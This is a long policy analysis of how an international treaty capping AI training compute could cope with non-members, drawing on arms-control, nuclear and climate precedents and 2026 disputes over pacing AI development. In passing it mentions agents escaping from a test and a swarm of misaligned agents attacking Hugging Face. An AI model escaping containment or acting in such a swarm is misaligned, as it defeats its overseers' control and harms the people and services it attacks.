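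Russia's conduct probably mattered more than China's absence in the US decision to leave the INF Treaty. The United States cited Russia's conduct as its legal ground for withdrawing, NATO endorsed the accusation, and Washington had stayed in the treaty through more than two decades of China's build-up. But China's absence gave the United States less reason to save the treaty. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser in 2018, had argued as early as 2011 that the treaty should either include other countries or end. The day after the withdrawal, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he wanted to put new missiles in Asia. Nobody can know whether the United States would have stayed if Russia had complied.

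States outside the treaty may also have influenced Russia's decision to violate it. In 2007 President Putin complained that other countries, including some near Russia, were acquiring missiles that Russia could not have. That October, Russia and the United States together invited every state to join the ban, without success. So even if one member could have tolerated an outsider indefinitely, the outsider can weaken the treaty by changing what the other members want.

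### Limits that depend on the rival's conduct

Members can write their response to a rival into the treaty through a conditional limit, which binds them only while the rival stays below a stated level. Naval treaties between the world wars used conditional limits. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, while France and Italy stayed out of that part of the agreement. An "escalator clause" let a member build more if its security was threatened by new ships from a country outside these limits.

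Japan refused to sign the next naval treaty, in 1936, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons. After Japan would not disclose its building plans, the members used a clause in the treaty to raise the limit to 45,000 tons in 1938. They had no reliable information about what Japan was building. It was already at work on the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons.

Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing.

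The timing would be tight. If members want to keep a lead of *m* months, and need *t* months to notice the rival's progress and restart their own, the formula becomes:

months before members must decide to resume = (g − m) ÷ r − t

Members with a seven-month lead, a two-month reserve and a three-month reaction time could wait only two months if the rival moved at full pace, or seven if it moved at half pace. If their lead was really four months and the rival moved at full pace, the wait would be minus one month, meaning the freeze was unsafe from the start. Members could easily misjudge their lead by three months when a non-member admits no inspectors.

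A conditional limit gives the rival a reason to hold back, since members will lift the limit if it races. But members can also use the condition as an excuse not to slow down. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches criticises an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, arguing that one of them would always refuse. A treaty could reduce this problem by specifying what evidence releases members from the limit and how far they may then exceed it.

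### Limits that preserve a lead

Members could instead slow down only as much as their lead allows. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei accepted that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down without enough of a lead. He proposed building a large lead and spending part of it on safety, for example six months of a two-year lead.

If the rival keeps its full pace, members can give up *g* − *m* months of progress in total, however they spread them out. With a lead of seven months and a reserve of three, they can give up four, for example by stopping for four months or working at three-quarters speed for 16. If their slowdown also cut the rival's pace to three-quarters, they could continue at that speed indefinitely without reducing their lead.

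A treaty could achieve something similar with a cap that rises on a schedule. The compute used for frontier training has recently doubled about every six months. A cap that doubled once a year would halve that rate of growth without restricting algorithmic progress.

This design depends less on guessing the rival's plans, although members would still need to know *g*. But it gains little time if the lead is short, and members would keep training more dangerous models. A rival that might otherwise join would have good reason to see the treaty as a plan to keep it behind.

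### Duties that do not depend on the rival

Some duties help a member even if nobody else accepts them. If a developer reports that its agents have escaped from a test, other developers can look for the same fault, whether or not China has signed anything. The US–China incident channel serves a similar interest. Protecting model weights matters even more when a rival is outside the treaty, because a stolen model could erase the members' lead in a day.

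The main argument against partial limits barely applies to these duties, because they slow members very little. They can still delay training. Anthropic says it postponed its next pre-training run partly to improve the security of the model's weights. But Lifland estimates that the postponement barely delays dangerous capabilities, so similar duties could not replace a cap.

Members would also need to check that developers were meeting such duties. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run, and nobody outside will see when the run begins. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like employees have. Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily. A treaty could require this in every member state, and having evaluators in place would be useful preparation if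 the rival later agreed to a cap.

### The 2026 dispute over pacing

Amodei published the first essay on 12 September 2026. His two reasons for slowing down were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that the July attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of misaligned agents could behave. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety work. He called the goal "pacing the frontier", which is also the title of an open letter the essay links to.

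Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed coordination among companies in democracies and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He did not ask for a halt. In the November essay, he called stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also said the United States should seek cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced.

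Amodei wants a slowdown of a year or two, but thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States could not slow down for that long and keep its lead unless Chinese progress slowed too. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese progress would slow enough for the United States to regulate alone. Lifland disagrees, because the slowdown he considers necessary is far longer than any estimate of the lead.

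President Trump rejected the idea. Castillo and Chan report that the day after the essay appeared, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) adds that he called efforts to slow development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. After his summit with Xi later that month, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". His position makes sense if being overtaken would be disastrous. But he also claimed a lead of one to two years, which would leave room to slow down more than Amodei's estimate would allow.

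A government can accept safety measures such as embedded evaluation and still refuse to slow down AI development. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September, advocated similar steps.

China's Foreign Ministry objected to Amodei's description of China. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. The complaint has some basis, since Amodei wants China to cooperate on pacing while the United States continues to deny it the best chips. MIRI's draft treaty would offer China more, because members would by default approve chip sales to each other.

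Chinese officials have their own worries about AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security called in September for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI's security risks. That suggests some interest in safety rules, but neither he nor Guo committed China to slowing down if the United States did.

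## The effect of leaving out major developing states

No developing state except China could soon overtake the members of a compute treaty. Countries outside the United States and China have together received about 18% of the AI compute supplied since 2022, and most developing states have very little. A developing state can still weaken a treaty by staying out. It may host data centres where foreign companies train models that their own governments forbid, or its researchers and customers may help developers keep working outside the limits. Even a state with few of these can withhold the votes, customs records and police help that members need to enforce the rules.

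### Data centres in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia matter mainly as hosts for data centres. Both have energy, land and money, and can build quickly. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that speed matters more than energy prices or tax incentives, and estimates that a one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life.

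In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and its partners planned to use 1 gigawatt of it and to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. At 1 kilowatt each, the full campus would hold about 5 million H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of all AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, has spoken of reaching 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and about 6 by 2034.

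The US has so far approved many fewer chips than these plans imply. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42, the Emirati company building the Abu Dhabi campus, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. A Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each company could have about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Under the earlier assumptions, that is enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 36 days, or 10^27 in a year.

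The effect of the Emirates' absence would depend on who runs the chips. If the United States were a member, it could order OpenAI to obey the cap in Abu Dhabi as well as in Texas. It would have much less authority over chips that G42 owned and rented to others, although it could block further chip sales to G42.

### How a training run moves abroad

Environmental economists measure leakage as a rate:

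leakage rate = increase in the restricted activity among non-members ÷ reduction among members

A climate agreement with a leakage rate of 10% still achieves 90% of the intended cut. Leakage does more damage to a compute cap, because one training run can be enough to create a dangerous model. If members stopped frontier training on a million H100s and 10% of that capacity reappeared at a single site in a non-member state, that site could reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

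The move abroad has several steps, and members can intervene at most of them:

1. A developer cannot do a run at home, because its government forbids it or suppliers will not sell it the chips.
2. It rents capacity abroad, or sets up a subsidiary there to buy chips.
3. The foreign operator imports the chips under its own name.
4. The developer's engineers log in from home and train the model.
5. They copy the weights home, while the chips stay where they are.

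Chinese companies have already used this route in several ways to get around American export controls. Some own the foreign sites. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* counts six Alibaba Cloud data centres in Malaysia. Others bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Chris McGuire, the former US official, said a gap in the rules had let them do so without a licence, "very likely at scale", according to The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026). New American guidance was meant to close the gap, but it did not require data centres to stop using the chips they already had.

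In the most prominent case, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged in July 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained models on advanced Nvidia systems in Thailand. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* also relays a report that Moonshot had combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers, because neither had enough chips, and had improved the links between separate data centres. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House. If the allegation is right, a developer can already combine rented computing capacity to train a frontier model.

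These companies were evading another country's export controls, and Beijing had little reason to stop them. Under a treaty that included China, the Chinese government would have promised to prevent such runs, and it could punish managers who live in China. Leakage would then be harder than it is today for a private company, though not for a member government that secretly wanted the run.

### When control of chip supply is enough

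Members can prevent leakage most easily before the chips arrive. No state in the Gulf, Southeast Asia, Africa or Latin America makes leading AI chips, so a host that cannot buy them from members cannot build a large cluster. This works only if every major supplier takes part. If China stayed out, Huawei could sell to the same hosts, though it has few chips to spare for now. Asianet Newsable reports that Chinese customers wait up to six months for large servers with domestic chips.

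Refusing new sales does not affect chips already abroad. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). At the 2025 price, that sum would buy about 150,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in under three weeks. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which the company denies. Buyers can also act before a ban, as Chinese developers did when they tried to reserve foreign capacity before the American rule on remote access appeared in November 2026.

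Members also need to know who is using the chips. The November rule covers customers from elsewhere who train models for Chinese companies, as Holland & Knight explain, but an exporter has to learn about them from the data centre's own checks. A limit on each customer's share may still allow very large training runs. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Nvidia told data centre clients to sell no more than 49% of their capacity to Chinese companies. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 49% of the capacity could reach 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

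The same article reports that Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data centre about renting clusters of 8,000 or more chips. Controls aimed at a few countries can therefore move demand elsewhere. The American rule partly avoids this by limiting remote access worldwide. But Ryan Fedasiuk, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, said in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the result would depend on enforcement.

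A host government can make enforcement much easier without joining the treaty. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating whether companies sent servers on to undeclared destinations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Treaty members could learn more from records like these than from satellites, but a government that considered the treaty unjust could stop sharing them.

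### India's researchers and customers

India matters more for its researchers than its chips. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that about 5% of the top AI researchers in 2022 earned their first degree in India, and that only about a fifth of the Indian researchers in its sample still worked in India. If the United States and Europe joined a treaty, most of India's leading researchers would therefore already be subject to members' laws.

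If the treaty banned some AI research, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would, Indian researchers abroad could go home to continue work that had become illegal where they lived. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that even a few such moves could greatly strengthen a non-member's programme. Members would have a much weaker legal claim over an Indian citizen working in India than over their own researchers abroad.

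Returning researchers would need compute. The Indian government's subsidised pool had about 38,000 chips by late 2025. If they were all H100s at one site, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in 76 days, although the pool includes other chips and several companies operate it. Google has also announced a gigawatt-scale site at Visakhapatnam, so India may soon become an important host of data centres too.

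India is already a large market for AI. Sam Altman said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users there. The MIRI team suggests that members ban imports of AI services from non-members, so that companies cannot profit by ignoring the limits. The ban would hurt those companies much less if they could still sell to 1.4 billion Indians. The team also expects companies in non-member states to lobby against joining, since they would collect the profits from a more powerful model while everyone shared the danger.

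### Votes and cooperation

African states have 54 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly but very little compute. One of the continent's larger projects, by Cassava Technologies, planned for 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and 12,000 more across Africa. The General Assembly cannot impose a compute cap, but the treaty's members might want its support for a new inspection agency. They would also need nine of the 15 votes in the Security Council, and no veto, to impose binding sanctions.

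Broad support also helps members enforce the treaty. Smuggled chips often pass through third countries, where catching them depends on local customs inspections. A trade ban works better if other governments apply it. And if members ever seized a non-member's chips, they would have trouble claiming to act for humanity if most governments had rejected the treaty.

Brazil and Indonesia have influence of this kind, but they are also potential hosts. Fedasiuk suggests that Brazil was one of the countries named in the November rule because it has a lot of computing power and relatively loose requirements to disclose who operates a business.

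The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how much a treaty's nuclear-armed members may need the support of members without nuclear weapons. In 1995, 25 years after it took effect, its members had to decide by majority vote whether to extend it. South Africa, which had dismantled its own bombs, helped broker an indefinite extension in return for new commitments on disarmament. Many states later concluded that the nuclear powers had not kept those commitments. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

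### India and the nuclear order

India objected that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only states that exploded a device before 1 January 1967. China, which tested in 1964, could therefore keep its weapons, while India, which had not tested, would have to give up the option of building them permanently. In 1965 India had supported a UN resolution asking for an acceptable balance of obligations between states with and without nuclear weapons, and it did not think the final text provided one.

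India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and called it a peaceful explosion. In May 1998 it announced five more tests and declared itself a nuclear power. Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, defended the tests that year in the article *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. The United States imposed sanctions but had lifted most of them by the end of 2001.

India probably built the bomb more because of the threat from China than because the Non-Proliferation Treaty was unfair. It lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear weapon two years later. Brazil also rejected the treaty as discriminatory and ran a secret enrichment programme, but it had no nuclear-armed enemy. It agreed to mutual inspections with Argentina in 1991 and joined the treaty in 1998, the year of India's second series of tests.

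The objection still had some substance. In 1988 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi proposed that all states eliminate nuclear weapons by 2010 and that states like India promise not to build them in the meantime. The nuclear powers did not take up the offer, so nobody knows whether India would have kept to it. The unequal rule also helped the bomb's supporters in India, who could present building it as resistance to an unjust system.

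India agreed to open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspectors and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing in return for a 2008 exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. It kept its weapons and could now buy reactors and uranium from abroad. The exemption brought more of India's nuclear industry under inspection, but it also gave India much of what other states had received for giving up the bomb. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. A state could reasonably conclude that it would benefit from holding out if it is large enough and the United States wants its friendship.

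A compute cap could avoid the worst of this by setting the same limit for every member, but it would still favour states that were ahead when it began. American and Chinese companies could keep running models they had already trained above the cap, while an Indian company could never train one. A limit on chip production would be harder on latecomers, because it would roughly preserve the current distribution of compute, in which the United States has 72%.

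The US AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, clearly showed countries their place in an American-designed order. It divided them into allies, adversaries and a middle group that faced limits on chip imports. Fulcrum's *Will Southeast Asian Countries Pass the US's Heightened Export Controls* notes that the middle group included every Southeast Asian country except Cambodia and Myanmar. India, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia were also in it.

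Negotiators could reduce the grievance by setting a date to review the cap, or by letting latecomers use models that members had trained before the cap. They could also share control more widely than the two-state council in the draft by Scher and colleagues, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the agency's 35-member board, which has 13 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology and 22 filled by election. India has long sat on that board despite rejecting the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a state can help run an inspection agency before it accepts all the limits.

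### Access in return for restraint

Another way to win over states with little compute is to offer them benefits in return for restraint. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members able to help others are expected to do so, with particular regard for developing areas. Wasil and colleagues find that the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban offers similar help with peaceful chemistry.

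Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) adapts this bargain to AI. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI widely, and use their control of chips to stop non-members from undercutting them. The MIRI team's narrower offer would let members use the coalition's supervised clusters for socially beneficial work. Lower-income countries would also receive technical help, and richer members would pay more of the monitoring costs.

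Supervised compute would be harder to divert than nuclear aid. India, for example, used a Canadian reactor for its 1974 nuclear test. In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Treaty members could see what each user was running on a supervised cluster, and the user would have no chips to divert. But the user would also be left with no hardware if the relationship ended.

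A government will accept the bargain if:

chance that members keep the promise × value of access > value of what it gives up

Suppose a government values the access at 60 and the freedom it gives up at 30. It should join only if it thinks members are more than 50% likely to keep their promise.

A major developing state has recent reasons to doubt that benefits promised in return for accepting limits would last. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. In June 2026 an American directive required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until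 the government lifted the controls. A hospital abroad that depended on the models would have lost access to them.

Members could make the promise more believable by delivering compute early, using several suppliers, and requiring a joint decision before anyone could cut off a user. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for states that lose their normal supply. A compute reserve could work similarly, with clusters in several countries and written conditions for access. A reserve of 200,000 H100-equivalents would be only 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but enough to give 100 states 2,000 each.

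Putting the chips on a developing state's own territory would be the most convincing way to promise it compute, but also the riskiest for members. If the state later left the treaty, it could keep the chips and train models on them. Hardware licences might protect both sides, provided the state had a real say in renewals.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Neither the United States nor China has offered developing states access in return for a compute cap, though both are competing for those states' support. The United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition for secure AI supply chains, in December 2025. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026.

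The United Arab Emirates signed the Pax Silica declaration early in 2026. Abu Dhabi wanted to secure American chips through close ties with Washington, according to Varghese's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains*. India, which was not on the original list, signed in February during its own AI Impact Summit. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, cited India's large talent pool and the benefits for its chip industry, according to Financial Express' *India-US sign Pax Silica declaration*.

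WAICO appeals more to a desire for equal status. Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), but that is only about a thousand a year for all of them.

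The table compares the signatories of Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration of 15 November with WAICO's founders and with the countries that the November rule singled out for new licences. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists the signatories, and Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists the founders.

| State | Signed San Francisco Declaration | Founded WAICO | New US licence requirement |
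|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Yes, with exemptions |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | No |
| India | Yes | No | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes, with exemptions |
| Malaysia | No | Yes | Yes, with exemptions |
| Indonesia | No | Yes | Yes, with exemptions |
| Brazil | No | Yes | Yes, with exemptions |
| South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia | No | Yes | No |

The Emirates and Singapore signed the declaration one day before the United States announced the new licences for them. Membership of the American group evidently does not guarantee easier access to chips, so membership is less useful as a reward for restraint.

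Many of these governments would prefer not to choose. Kazakhstan has joined both bodies. Brookings describes a draft US State Department letter, reported in August, which said that signatories of Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. It is unclear whether the department sent it. If the department enforced that policy, a compute treaty built on Pax Silica could lose Brazil, Indonesia and the ten African founders of WAICO from the start.

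In their statements, developing states have asked for access to AI and a say in governing it far more than for limits on it. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa, Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates, called for the United Nations to lead global AI governance and for rules that met the needs of the Global South. At India's summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi urged wider access to AI, and the voluntary declaration that followed dealt much more with access than with restrictions on development. Kratsios told the same summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

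The UN's AI dialogue is open to all member states, so it could give developing countries the voice they want. But the General Assembly limited the dialogue to non-military matters when creating it in 2025. It could cover access to compute and the needs of latecomers, while the United States and China would have to settle military questions elsewhere.

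## How membership grows or unravels

Governments will decide whether to join a compute treaty partly based on who else has joined. A country that stays out can lose trade and access to chips if many important states are members, but if few are, it may do better to keep building up compute while the members limit theirs. A treaty that starts with only some of the states it needs can therefore grow or collapse, and economists who study environmental agreements have worked out some of the conditions for each outcome.

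### Why voluntary treaties are often small or shallow

A state free-rides when it benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines how free-riding affects treaties that no outside authority can enforce. Such a treaty lasts only if each member would rather stay than leave. In the first model, the number of members, the terms and the behaviour of non-members all depend on one another. In the second, countries face the same choice repeatedly and members can punish a defector, but only in ways they would not later prefer to negotiate away. In both models, a treaty can do little better than no treaty when many countries share the resource.

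An example with identical countries shows why. Each unit of pollution that any country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because further cuts would cost it more than it gained from them. In a treaty with *m* members, each member counts the benefit to all *m* and cuts *m* units. If one member leaves, it goes back to cutting one unit, and each remaining member cuts one unit less than before. The leaver saves (*m*² − 1)/2 in costs and loses 2(*m* − 1) in benefits.

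| Members | Saved by leaving | Lost by leaving | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Stay |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6 | Leave |
| 10 | 49.5 | 18 | Leave |

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, reports the same result for a similar model of climate treaties, in which only groups of two or three countries are stable, however many countries there are and however bad the damage. He calls this the "small coalition paradox". A bigger treaty can survive if it is shallow, meaning that it requires little more than its members would have done anyway.

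These results depend on the assumptions that countries care only about their own welfare, that the harm is the sum of many small contributions, and that nobody can punish a free-rider on issues outside the treaty, such as trade. They also depend on members adjusting their cuts, but not abandoning the treaty, when someone leaves.

Frontier AI fits some of these assumptions badly. The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, so even a treaty with two members could cover most of the problem. The harm might also come from a single training run. In that case, a government would gain nothing by free-riding if it believed its own run could be the fatal one, but would otherwise still be tempted. Nordhaus did not model a catastrophic threshold, but he warns that one would create a different kind of instability. Several combinations of countries might each be enough to avoid the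 disaster, so groups of countries could keep joining and leaving.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposed a club to solve free-riding. Members would charge at least a minimum price for each ton of carbon dioxide emitted and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon went into each product, because its purpose is to get countries to join.

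He tested the idea with a model of 15 regions, each a country or a group of countries. He combined four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%, and looked in each case for a membership that no group of regions would want to change. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 or $25 a ton, a tariff of 2% or more brought in all or nearly all of them. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

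His figures for the United States show how the tariff works when the carbon price is $25 and all other high-income countries have joined.

| Tariff on non-members | Yearly US gain if it joins | Yearly US gain if it stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion | $7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4% | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | $44.1 billion |

The whole change comes from trade. The United States would lose $15.6 billion to other countries' tariffs if it stayed out, but would gain $36.7 billion by taxing imports from the remaining non-members if it joined.

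The club fails at $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the harm from a tariff does not. At middling tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than a $50 target because so few regions joined. Negotiators of a compute treaty would face the same choice between stricter limits and more members. A cap of 10^24 FLOP requires far more restraint than one of 10^27, so the same penalty for staying out would probably persuade fewer states with frontier developers to join.

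Nordhaus assumes that non-members do not retaliate, and would amend trade law to forbid it. He also assumes that a small tariff benefits the members that impose it. Both assumptions look doubtful for AI. An embargo on AI chips costs the seller revenue, and a ban on foreign AI services deprives the buyer of something useful, so members would be tempted to stop enforcing either. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, had already cautioned that trade restrictions strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy. He preferred to break the climate problem into separate but linked agreements. AI negotiators could likewise handle chip sales, model security and training caps separately, so that a dispute over one would not cause the others to fail.

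Rewards for joining can also destabilise a treaty. Nordhaus gives the example of three regions that share a surplus of 300 equally and decide by majority. Two of them can vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and the third can then offer one of them a better deal. If members of a compute treaty shared chips or models, they could avoid some of this instability by specifying each member's share in the treaty text.

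### A simple joining model

The same ideas fit into one line. A state joins when:

cost of restraint (*c*) < benefit of access (*b*) + penalty on outsiders (*p*) × members' share of the world market (*s*)

The cost of restraint includes the fear that a rival outside the treaty will catch up. The benefit is what members share only with each other, such as the access bargains with developing states. The penalty is what the state would suffer if every other market closed to it, so *s* counts the other members' markets.

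If *c* = 3, *b* = 1 and *p* = 5, joining is worthwhile when 3 is less than 1 + 5*s*, that is, when members hold more than 40% of the market. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

The 40% market share is a tipping point. If members hold 45% of the market, every similar state outside wants to join, and each one that does makes the penalty worse for those still outside. But if a member with 10% of the market leaves before anyone joins, the remaining members hold 35%, and all of them would do better outside. The same states could therefore end up with nearly universal membership or none at all, depending on the members' initial market share.

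### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known treaty to use both trade penalties and a minimum participation clause. It limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly CFCs, which were used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Barrett (1999) lists the ozone layer and the climate among problems that, in their basic form, resemble the prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

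The Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of its taking effect. Later rules banned CFC exports to non-members and imports from them of products containing CFCs. A country that made refrigerators for export could therefore lose customers by staying out. The treaty could not take effect until it had at least 11 ratifications, from parties that accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. This assured the first countries to ratify that they would not be cutting alone. It also meant that when the trade penalties began, they restricted non-members' access to a large market.

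Every UN member state eventually joined. A common explanation for South Korea's decision to join in 1992 is that it feared losing export markets. Taiwan could not join, but it followed the protocol's schedule anyway, partly to avoid the restrictions. China and India held out until richer members agreed in 1990 to pay for their conversion to other chemicals, which suggests that the penalties were not enough for everyone. The money, the penalties and the new substitutes arrived at about the same time, so nobody can say precisely how much each contributed.

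The ozone problem was also unusually easy. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that cutting CFCs would cost the United States, the biggest consumer, $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. CFC manufacturers could also sell substitutes, whereas a developer that gives up frontier training has no replacement product that does the same job.

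Copying the two-thirds clause would work badly for compute. The United States holds about 72% of the world's compute, so it could bring the treaty into force alone. The treaty could also take effect without China, since all other countries together hold about 90%. Negotiators who wanted to ensure that both superpowers joined would do better to name them as states that must ratify, but that would give each a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states that must ratify it, and it has never taken effect because several of them have not.

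### The landmine withdrawals of 2025

The 1997 landmine treaty had more than 160 members in 2025 and imposed no trade penalties on non-members. Russia, China and the United States never joined. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving, citing the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave. All five gave formal notice that summer, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

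In the joining model, the penalty here is zero, so the number of members doesn't affect a state's decision. A state stays while the benefit, mainly its reputation and the humanitarian value of the ban, outweighs the disadvantage of doing without mines. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 greatly increased that disadvantage for Russia's neighbours. Norway also borders Russia but chose to stay, so the danger alone doesn't explain why others left. But four governments moved to leave together and a fifth soon followed, which suggests that leaving is easier when other states are leaving too.

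The withdrawals did not make the treaty collapse, because Finland's mines did not make countries far from Russia less safe. But if one member left a compute cap and trained a far more capable model, every other member, wherever it was, would have to reconsider its own membership. Mines are also quicker to replace than AI chips. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012 and could make new ones, but a state that had given up its chips would take much longer to get them back.

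### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

One group of AI safety advocates has designed an agreement that middle powers could found without the United States or China. It would combine a verification system like the one in MIRI's draft with pressure. The group expects middle powers will otherwise have to ally with one superpower and hope it respects their independence if it wins the race, a choice the group calls the "Vassal's Wager".

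The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The drafters chose this level because it would let members put real pressure on a superpower but could be reached without one as a founder. Until then, members would not have to antagonise anyone or make large sacrifices.

From activation, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of their AI services. Further penalties would depend on what an outsider did:

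1. As it crossed agreed limits on AI research, members would tighten export controls and then impose targeted sanctions.
2. If it went on, they would move to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation.
3. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence before any attack took place.

All members would take each step together, so a superpower could not easily single one out for revenge. The drafters hope superpowers would eventually prefer to join, because whichever joined first would leave its rival facing almost the whole world economy.

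The population requirement looks harder to meet than the economic one. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have roughly 30% of the world's GDP but only about 9% of its people. India would add almost 18% of the world's people. Without India, the founders would need several other large developing countries, whose governments have so far shown more interest in access to AI than in limits on it.

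On the illustrative numbers, 20% of the market is also too little to attract a state for which restraint costs 3, since 1 + 5 × 0.2 is only 2. It may still be enough to keep the founders in the treaty, because most middle powers have no frontier developer to restrain. If their cost is 1.5, joining is worthwhile once the treaty covers more than 10% of the market. To grow from 20% to 40%, the treaty would then need to attract states with costs between 1.5 and 3.

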